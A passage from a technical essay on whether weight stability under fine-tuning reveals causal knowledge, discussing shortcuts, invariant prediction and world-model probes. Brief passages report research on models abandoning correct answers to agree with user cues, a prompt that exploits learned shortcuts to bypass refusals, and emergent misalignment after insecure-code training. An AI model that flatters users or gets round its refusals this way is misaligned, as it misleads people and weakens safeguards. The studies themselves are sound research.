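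Return to the seaside town, and suppose that a model sees who is wearing shorts but not the weather. On a sunny day each person has a 0.8 chance of wearing shorts and, separately, a 0.8 chance of buying an ice cream. On a grey day both chances are 0.1. The training data come equally from this town and a greyer one:

| Quantity | Sunny town | Grey town | Both towns pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of sun | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
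| Ice cream, given shorts | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Ice cream, if the council hands out shorts to everyone | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

A model that minimises its average loss will predict 0.64 for someone in shorts, which is wrong in both towns. More data from the same two towns will only make the 0.64 estimate more precise. If other towns are added, the number will change, but the model will still predict an average across towns unless the input also shows which town the person is in or what the weather is like.

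Fine-tuning on the grey town moves the prediction from 0.64 to 0.43. The loss falls, but the model has swapped one correlation for another. It would still overestimate the effect of free shorts, after which only 17% of people would buy ice cream. This error becomes serious when developers use a predictive model to choose actions, because those actions are interventions, like the council's free shorts. The example also counts against the proposal, because the shortcut's weights move in the grey town but would stay the same in a new town with sun on 30% of days, even though they don't encode a cause in either case.

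One reply is that a large network can infer the missing variable. For example, if the text mentions sunglasses and sun cream, the network can infer that it was sunny. That would improve its predictions, but static data may not be enough to determine whether the inferred variable is the cause or another symptom. Different causal systems can produce identical data, as in the example of the two towns with wrappers.

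A stronger reply is that text is full of causal knowledge. A model that predicts scientific writing well has to learn that the moon causes tides and that correlation does not imply causation. People also learn most of their science by reading, without running the experiments. A clinical trial report is static data too, but it records the results of an intervention. This reply seems right, and it weakens any claim that pretraining cannot teach causes, but it doesn't show that a model uses this knowledge whenever it makes a prediction. A model might explain confounding correctly in one answer and rely on a confounded cue in the next.

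Some also argue that compression favours causal knowledge. One fact about sunshine explains why shorts, ice cream and sun cream occur together, while separate rules linking each pair take more space and need exceptions. A larger model that compresses its data better should therefore discard the shallow rules. It may well discard shortcuts that don't improve its predictions once it knows the cause. But some shortcuts still improve predictions, as the wrappers did in the ice-cream regression, so a model that predicted as well as possible would keep them alongside the true cause. If large models usually learn both causes and useful correlations, as the Waterbirds network did, then a model can learn causes in pretraining without the stability of its weights distinguishing them from correlations.

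### Good predictions without the underlying law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used transfer to test whether a model had learned the system behind its data. Their inductive-bias probe fine-tunes a model many times on small invented tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the system, such as the position of the pieces on a board. It then checks how the model extrapolates. If $\phi(x)$ is the state that an input $x$ leads to and $\hat{m}_D$ is the model after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, one of the measures is

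$$P\left(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\right)$$

A model that has learned the state should treat two inputs alike if they lead to the same state. A companion measure checks whether the model usually distinguishes inputs that lead to different states.

In Vafa and colleagues' main experiment, a transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the positions of planets from 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force, and it did poorly. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its star and $r$ is the distance between them. When they searched for a formula that matched the model's predictions,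 using five different samples of solar systems, they got a different nonsensical law each time. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, which does not involve distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had the true state as its input.

Results were similar for the board game Othello. The models' top-ranked next move was legal about 90% of the time, yet they made little use of the board when learning new tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84, respectively.

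Vafa and colleagues also found that the models tended to rely on which next moves were legal instead of on the full board. Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, and the models were more likely to treat such boards alike than boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. The model had been pretrained to predict the next move, and it had apparently kept enough information about the board to do that. It still relied on this coarse summary in new tasks that required more detail, which makes the summary a shortcut as Geirhos and colleagues define the term.

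### When fine-tuning damages correct knowledge

The inductive-bias probe relies on fine-tuning, which can change the knowledge the probe is meant to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbital experiment and also tried freezing the pretrained model and training a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 sets of simulations outside the range of the training data, the linear probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so the model's processing accounted for some of the linear probe's accuracy. The model's own predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true force after full fine-tuning, and 0.65 after fine-tuning only the last layer.

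The weights in the later blocks of the network changed by about 10% of their norm, and those blocks' activations no longer resembled the originals, while the early blocks behaved almost as before. Internò and colleagues then picked the 20% of neurons in the later blocks whose weights had changed most. The best correlation between any of these neurons and the planet's speed fell by about 0.15, as did the best correlation with its distance from the star. The encoding of mass did not change.

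Newton's law depends on distance, so distance still mattered. A search for stable weights would have missed these neurons because their weights had changed so much. Together with the boxes that survived clean data, this means that stability can mislead in both directions, since weights that encode correct knowledge can change while shortcuts persist.

Internò and colleagues say that the model discarded changing quantities and fell back on constant ones to fit a narrow dataset, in which every star had the same mass. The narrow data probably contributed, but a constant alone cannot explain a force that varies along an orbit. The encoding of mass may have survived simply because fitting the new data did not require changing it. A drop of 0.15 in the best correlation is also well short of complete erasure.

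It is less clear how much physics the model had learned in the first place. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the checkpoint that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it represented space poorly. The model treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and position could be read linearly from its token embeddings with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues then trained new models on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to the inputs. When a model was given 100 past positions, the shape of the orbit's ellipse could be read from it with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. When it was given only two, the $R^2$ rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

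They call the long-memory model Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. A model that mainly fits curves can therefore still give a fairly good reading of the force. The probe's correlation of 0.91 in the original model corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.83, so it is weak evidence that the model computed forces. Internò and colleagues regard the two papers as complementary. In their view, ordinary training produces an approximate version of the physics, and the extra constraints produce an exact one.

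The ellipse is a useful test for the proposal because it would hold in every new solar system of this kind, so weights that encoded it could stay stable through many rounds of fine-tuning. But the ellipse alone would not be enough to predict what happens to the planet if the star suddenly loses half its mass.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it was before. Internò and colleagues tested models that had not learned to predict simulated supernovae. Probes on the frozen models detected almost no trace of total internal energy, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, because the model had learned the quantity during the test.

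### Shortcuts that persist in language models

Recent work on language models has found the same kind of persistence in biases that researchers did not plant. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction data and on each other's. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014.

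The groups were loose. Itzhak and colleagues also used LoRA, whose frozen weights might favour persistence, but they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, traced one shortcut to particular attention heads. Language models often abandon a correct answer when the user adds a cue such as "I think the answer is B". Such cues are presumably right more often than not in ordinary text, so following them helps prediction, but they do not make an answer true. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The same few heads handled four kinds of cue, including a false earlier answer attributed to the model.

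The heads already existed after pretraining. Gupta and colleagues copied some of the heads' weights, which determine what a head attends to and what it passes on, from the base model into the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model followed cues about as often as before, so fine-tuning's changes to those weights had little effect on the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues did not copy all the weights involved or measure whether the copied weights were among the most stable. If those weights were, a search for causal knowledge would have identified a tendency to agree with the user.

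The later stages of training mostly strengthened the shortcut. The final round of reinforcement learning increased the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. To locate the change, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the models from before and after this round. For suggested answers, the swap moved the effect of cues in each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level. But post-training as a whole did not always strengthen the shortcut. On plain text without chat formatting, four of the six finished models followed cues significantly less than their base versions.

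Reducing Gemma 2 2B's attention to the cue removed 75% of the wrong answers that a misleading cue had added and 76% of the improvement that a correct cue had brought. The heads evidently follow the cue whether or not it is right, as one would expect of a shortcut.

Fine-tuning also adds new shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on correlations between a sentence's grammatical form and its subject, and that a prompt can exploit this to bypass a model's refusals. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. It treats this misalignment as a shortcut that accompanies the coding task in the data. Its method blocked updates that made the model newly reliant on the shortcut.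 This removed all the misaligned answers from a 32-billion-weight model and kept 98% of the improvement in coding.

Some of these new shortcuts may be hard to detect in the weights. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) split the fine-tuning update into its singular directions and kept only the strongest. On a dataset of toxic and harmless comments, this reduced the accuracy gap caused by the shortcut by a factor of up to five and lowered overall accuracy by less than 2 points. The shortcut therefore seems to depend on the weaker directions of the update. Those directions can consist of small changes spread over many weights, and a search with a loose tolerance could count these weights as stable even though fine-tuning had stored a shortcut in them.

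## What stability under transfer can and cannot identify

Fine-tuning can leave a shortcut intact and damage correct knowledge, so stability alone does not show that something is causal. Statisticians have a method that infers causes from what stays the same across datasets, with a guarantee on its error rate, but comparing weights before and after fine-tuning does not meet the requirements for that guarantee.

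When the mechanism that produces an effect stays the same, the effect's relation to its direct causes stays the same, and so do the parameters under the conditions of the theorem by Bengio and colleagues. Invariance alone is not enough to identify causes, because a relation can also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed, or when it predicts a cause from its effect and the mechanisms that produce both are unchanged.

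### Inferring causes from invariance

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start with a target $Y$ and a list of variables that might cause it, observed in several environments. For every subset $S$ of those variables, their method tests whether a single equation fits everywhere:

$$Y^e = X_S^e\, \gamma + \varepsilon^e$$

The coefficients $\gamma$ must be the same in every environment $e$. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ must have the same distribution in each and be independent of the variables in $S$. The direct causes of $Y$ pass this test as long as no environment changed the mechanism of $Y$ itself. Other subsets may pass as well, so the method keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passed:

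$$\hat{S} = \bigcap_{S \text{ not rejected}} S$$

If the test rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the set of direct causes is among the accepted subsets at least 95% of the time. When it is, the intersection of those subsets contains only direct causes. The intersection may omit some causes, but with at least 95% probability it includes no false ones, however few or similar the environments are.

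In simulations of 100 kinds of linear system, the method's rate of false discoveries stayed within 5%, while each competing method's rate reached 40% or more in some systems. But the method often missed causes. It was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the 100 systems, while a competing method that exploits non-normal noise was the best in 54.

The seaside town example shows how this differs from looking for stable weights. Sunshine causes ice-cream sales, and sales cause wrappers in the bins. Suppose the noise is normally distributed, data are unlimited, and we compare the original town with one new environment at a time. If the empty set passes, sales have the same distribution in both environments, so there is no change to explain. The last column shows which weights stay the same when sales are regressed on both sunshine and wrappers.

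| New environment | Subsets that pass | Causes inferred | Stable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | All four | None | Both |
| Wrappers become unrelated noise | Empty set; sunshine | None | Neither |
| Sunshine varies more | Sunshine; sunshine and wrappers | Sunshine | Both |
| Sunshine has twice the effect on sales | None | None | Wrappers |

If nothing changes, every subset passes and the method identifies no cause. Scrambling the wrappers is a large change, but it only rules out wrappers as a cause. The method identifies the cause only when sunshine itself changes.

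In that successful case, the regression on both variables also passes the test, so the weight on wrappers, the shortcut, is as stable as the weight on sunshine, the cause. The method excludes wrappers only because the regression on sunshine alone passes too. A pretrained network is one fitted model, so using it is like testing a single subset, with no other passing subset to intersect it with.

In the last row, the new environment changes how sales respond to sunshine, which violates the method's main assumption. No subset passes, so the method identifies no causes, whereas a search for stable weights would return the shortcut.

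Missed changes also have opposite effects on the two approaches. With too little data to detect a change, more subsets pass the test, so the list of inferred causes shrinks. Short fine-tuning, a low learning rate or a coarse number format makes more weights look stable, so the list of supposed causes grows.

Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear systems with normal noise, the method finds all the direct causes if there is a separate intervention on every variable except the target and each shifts its variable's average. Sometimes one well-placed intervention is enough, as with sunshine. But even strong interventions can be useless when causes offset each other. For example, let $Y = X_2 + X_3$ plus noise, where $X_3$ is $-X_2$ plus its own noise. Setting either cause to zero can leave the distribution of $Y$ unchanged, and the method then identifies no causes from the two experiments.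 Such exact cancellation should be rare.

### Training a network to be invariant

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of variables such as sunshine and sales, whereas a neural network receives pixels or tokens. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, which trains a network to compute features for which the same final predictor is the best one in every environment. Enforcing this exactly is difficult, so the practical version uses a penalty:

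$$\min_{\varphi} \sum_e \left[ L_e(\varphi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} L_e(w \varphi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $\varphi$ is the network's output, $L_e$ is the loss in environment $e$, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $w$ is one extra weight, held at 1, that multiplies the output. The penalty is zero when $w$ has zero gradient in every environment, which means that fine-tuning $w$ alone on any of them would leave it unchanged. The method therefore trains a network to have one stable weight, so its failures are evidence about what such stability can establish.

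Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a failure in a very simple problem. The task is to predict a label of 1 or $-1$ from the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. The shape matches the label 90% of the time everywhere. The colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. The table gives half the squared error:

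| Predictor | Colour matches 80% | Colour matches 75% | Colour matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical invariant training | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical method relied on colour even more than ordinary training did. Its output always has the sign that the shape indicates, but its size is 0.956 when shape and colour agree and 0.294 when they disagree. The gradient on $w$ is the average of $\varphi^2$ minus the average of $\varphi Y$. In the test environment both averages are about 0.235, so the gradient is zero even though colour now usually indicates the wrong label. The weight $w$ only scales the whole output, so changing it cannot remove the output's dependence on colour. It stays stable because rescaling would not reduce the loss, even though the weights inside the network that bring in colour are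 wrong for the new data.

More training environments would not solve this as long as colour matched the label more than 72% of the time in all of them. The failure affects only confidence, since all three predictors choose the same class. In Arjovsky and colleagues' original problem, where colour was the stronger signal in training, the practical method correctly learned to use only shape, while ordinary training relied on colour and was wrong 90% of the time once colour reversed.

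*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines how many environments invariant risk minimization needs. The paper assumes that each input mixes features that have a fixed relation to the label and $d$ environmental features whose relation to the label varies. If the mixing is linear and there are more than $d$ environments, the method finds the best predictor that uses only the fixed features. With $d$ or fewer environments, it also relies on environmental features.

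The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised loss and behaves almost exactly like the ideal one in the training environments. In environments far enough from those, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor, and its accuracy falls almost to zero if the environmental correlations reverse. Their theorems concern this training method and its variants, not fine-tuning. Still, comparing one pretrained model with one fine-tuned version gives only two environments. In the linear case, two would be enough for only one environmental feature, and a corpus of web text presumably contains a great many.

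A perfectly invariant predictor can still be an effect of the target rather than a cause. *Learning Robust Models Using the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (Müller, Schmier et al., 2020) gives the example of a noisy measurement of the target. If the measuring device works the same way in every environment, its reading is a stable predictor, even though the target causes the reading. The paper's method keeps such predictors because they improve accuracy, while invariant causal prediction drops variables whose causal role is uncertain. Pretraining also rewards accuracy, so we should expect a network's stable weights to include many that use predictors of this kind.

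Müller and colleagues also describe how a hidden variable can make the search fail. If the variable influences both the target and its direct causes, and those causes vary between environments, the relation between the causes and the target may vary too, even though the target's mechanism hasn't changed.

### What fine-tuning offers instead

Pretraining pools data from many settings, which discards information. Peters and colleagues note that merging environments can only shrink the set of causes their method can identify. Fine-tuning one base model separately on many tasks would help more if the tasks changed different mechanisms.

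Invariant causal prediction does not need to know which variables an intervention affected, so it matters less that we don't know what changed between web text and instruction data. But the method does need the target's own mechanism to stay the same. A language model's target is the next token, and developers fine-tune largely to change how the next token follows from the text before it. Most fine-tuning therefore resembles the case in which sunshine's effect on sales doubled. Peters and colleagues extend their method to cases where a few of many environments disturb the target, but this requires setting those environments aside, which leaves nothing to compare when there are only two.

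The method can also fail if the division into environments depends on the target or its effects. This can happen in fine-tuning because developers often select examples for their good responses.

Even if fine-tuning met all these conditions, the invariant in the theory would be a conditional distribution, not a weight. Zhu and colleagues' experiment with rotated attention matrices showed that networks with identical outputs can differ in which weights stay stable under fine-tuning.

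A more faithful translation would start with variables that researchers can vary in the input. They would test whether the network's prediction given those variables stayed correct in each environment, and only then look for the weights responsible.

### Buying identification with assumptions

With stronger assumptions, we can identify causes from what stays stable and what changes. Reizinger and colleagues consider data grouped by environment, such as records of sunshine and ice-cream sales for several days in each of many towns. Suppose some towns are sunnier than others but people respond to sun in the same way everywhere. Once we know how sunny a town's past days were, its past sales don't help us predict whether tomorrow will be sunny. But past sunshine still helps us predict tomorrow's sales even when we know past sales, because it is a better guide to the town's climate. From this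 asymmetry we can infer that sunshine is the cause. A similar asymmetry appears if the towns have the same climate but people respond to sun differently from town to town.

The asymmetry depends on variation between groups, and it would disappear if every town had the same climate and the same response. The theorem also assumes that we observe both variables, that no hidden variable influences both, and that no dependence cancels out by coincidence. Recovering hidden variables from raw data has stricter requirements. The general result that Reizinger and colleagues cite needs as many interventions as variables, each acting on one variable.

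Web text may partly meet the theorem's main assumption, because the sentences in a document usually describe one setting, and the setting varies between documents. Pretraining data could therefore contain information about causal direction that a shuffled list of facts would not. But the theorem is about what the data determine. It gives no reason to expect a network to store causal direction in weights that change little during fine-tuning.

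Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, use fine-tuning as a source of information about causes, but they compare activations instead of weights. They fine-tune BERT to judge whether a review is positive and keep a frozen copy of the original. A small module learns to extract a component that is the same in the frozen and fine-tuned models' representations of a review. Another module extracts local features from the model's first layer, where shortcuts such as particular words should be easy to find. To classify a review, the system combines the review's stable component with local features from other reviews, repeats this 20 times and averages the results.

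The crucial assumption is that everything the two representations share comes from the causes of the label. The proposal therefore assumes something close to what it is meant to discover. Ordinary networks are unlikely to satisfy this assumption, because a fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the pretrained one and can inherit its shortcuts. The paper describes the causal graph as a scaffold for designing the training objective, and the stable component as a proxy rather than a recovered causal variable.

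The results bear out that caution. In one experiment, the researchers added a string such as "amazon.xxx" to the reviews, so that the apparent source of a review matched its sentiment 90% of the time in training. They then weakened and reversed the correlation. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy on which 100 is perfect:

| Method | String matches 90% | String matches 50% | String matches 10% |
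|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| Weight averaging | 91.3 | 69.6 | 47.4 |
| Causal fine-tuning | 90.6 | 70.1 | 49.2 |
| Stable component only | 91.1 | 66.8 | 42.3 |
| Local features only | 89.8 | 51.2 | 12.6 |
| Causal fine-tuning without the frozen model | 91.2 | 64.4 | 37.2 |

Causal fine-tuning did much better than ordinary fine-tuning after the reversal. The gain disappeared when the researchers replaced the frozen model's representation with a second copy of the fine-tuned one, so comparing the two models did help. But the stable component's score fell from 91.1 to 42.3 when the string became misleading. The score should hardly have changed if the component had contained only causes of sentiment, so the component must also have contained much of the shortcut.

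Averaging the weights from several points in training, which involves no causal assumptions, came within two points of causal fine-tuning after the reversal. In another experiment, where the shortcut was the use of common words such as "and", weight averaging scored higher on Amazon reviews, 59.8 to 56.4. Causal fine-tuning scored slightly higher when the researchers strengthened that shortcut.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim build stability into their method. One version is a network with a shared library of mechanisms and separate tables that record which mechanism produces each variable and which earlier variables feed into it. Fine-tuning freezes the library and learns new tables. For each variable, the network also learns a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much it relies on the library rather than on a predictor trained only on the new data. This number is learned from data held out from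 the rest of training, so it is evidence of whether an old mechanism still works, whereas the library's weights stay stable only because they are frozen.

They tested the approach on Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, after training on simpler operations such as maximum, minimum and remainder. A version that searches explicitly through possible structures needed about 20 examples to do nearly as well as a learner that was given the true structure. After 1,000 examples, the version trained by gradient steps still performed about midway between that level and the level reached by learning from the new data alone. In a separate test, the new task needed a kind of multiplication that the source data lacked, and both versions correctly fell back on the new data.

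The guarantees assume that the new task reuses mechanisms from the old one, that all variables are discrete and observed, and that there are no hidden common causes. An ordinary transformer has no separate library or tables, so it is not obvious where to look for the part that should stay fixed. The work also shows that a mechanism can be reusable even when there is no invariant relation for a statistical test to detect. In the earlier example, where a subtraction receives new inputs, invariant causal prediction would find nothing even though the subtraction is intact.

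### A test that could support the proposal

To test the proposal on an ordinary network, researchers would have to simulate the training data so that they knew its causal structure. They could generate days in many imaginary towns, each with perhaps ten variables, write the days out as tokens, and train a small transformer until its loss stopped falling. The data should include effects of the variables to be predicted, which the network could use as shortcuts. It should also include some tokens that will not appear in fine-tuning, so that some weights are known to be dead. The researchers would then fine-tune copies of the network in 32-bit precision, each on data with one mechanism changed. Some changes should affect causes and others effects, because Le Priol and colleagues found that the causal model's advantage can depend on which changes.

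Using stability to identify causal subnetworks would require predicting in advance which weights should stay still. Researchers could use half of the fine-tuning runs to find, for each mechanism, the weights that move when it changes and stay still when any other mechanism changes. The remaining runs would test whether the same weights respond to a different kind of change in the same mechanism. Weights that never move would not be assigned to any mechanism, which would exclude dead weights.

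The ice-cream regression shows why each mechanism needs more than one kind of change. In this table, "noisier" means that the variance of the noise rises from 1 to 3:

| Change | Mechanism affected | Sunshine weight | Wrapper weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sunshine has twice the effect on sales | Sales | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrappers become noisier | Wrappers | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Sales become noisier | Sales | 0.25 | 0.75 |

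The wrapper weight depends on both the wrapper mechanism and the sales mechanism, but the dependence on sales shows up only after the third change. Neither weight belongs to a single mechanism, so this regression would fail the test. A transformer that predicts every variable and has many more weights might pass.

The researchers should also continue training one copy on unchanged data, to see how far weights drift anyway. Overlap between the weights changed in different runs would mean little by itself, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to change many of the same weights even when the seed, the data or the algorithm differs. The researchers should instead test whether the overlap is greater between two runs that change the same mechanism than between two runs that change different ones. This pattern should appear with several pretraining seeds, and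 with plain gradient steps as well as AdamW.

The next step is to intervene by ablating the weights assigned to one mechanism. This should damage the network's predictions of that mechanism's variable and leave its predictions of other variables mostly intact. The effect should be more selective than that of ablating random weights, or weights of the same size from the same matrices.

Swapping weights would be a more demanding test. A researcher would start with two copies of the pretrained network, one adapted to a change in the sales mechanism and the other to a change in the wrapper mechanism. For each mechanism, the researcher would take the weights assigned to it from the copy adapted to its change and put them into the original network. If the mechanisms have separate weights, the resulting network should handle both changes at once, even though no network was trained on both. The two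 copies must come from the same pretrained network because separately trained networks may not implement the same function in the same weights.

These tests could all succeed even if the stable weights included shortcuts, so the researchers would also have to intervene on the simulated world. For example, they could add wrappers to the bins by hand, which does not change actual sales. If the network's predicted sales rise, and ablating weights from the stable set removes that rise, then the set contains a shortcut.

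The proposal would gain strong support if the predictions held across changes, seeds and optimisers, the ablations and swaps worked, and the stable set excluded shortcuts even in runs where those shortcuts remained valid. If the stable set failed only to exclude those shortcuts, stability would still be a valuable way to find reusable modules, but it would not identify causes. If much the same weights moved regardless of which mechanism changed, or if ablation was no more selective than it was for matched weights, the proposal would fail for that kind of network. Success in a sparse or modular network and failure in an ordinary one would suggest that the proposal depends on a sparse or modular architecture.

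Parts of this design already exist. Scherrer and colleagues used known causal graphs, but they gave each variable its own network, which built in the separation that the test is meant to detect. In Liu's toy network, the penalty on total change confined the lasting update to the one layer that was wrong, but that layer's weights remained far from the true ones, perhaps because several different sets of weights would have fitted the data equally well.

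Chen, Zhu and Wang predicted which components of a language model would matter after fine-tuning, then checked their predictions against the circuits of a fully fine-tuned model. They treated those circuits as the ground truth because the model solved the tasks with 100% accuracy. That is a reasonable standard for causal relevance inside the network, but testing whether a circuit corresponds to a cause in the world would require a task whose causal structure the researchers had specified.
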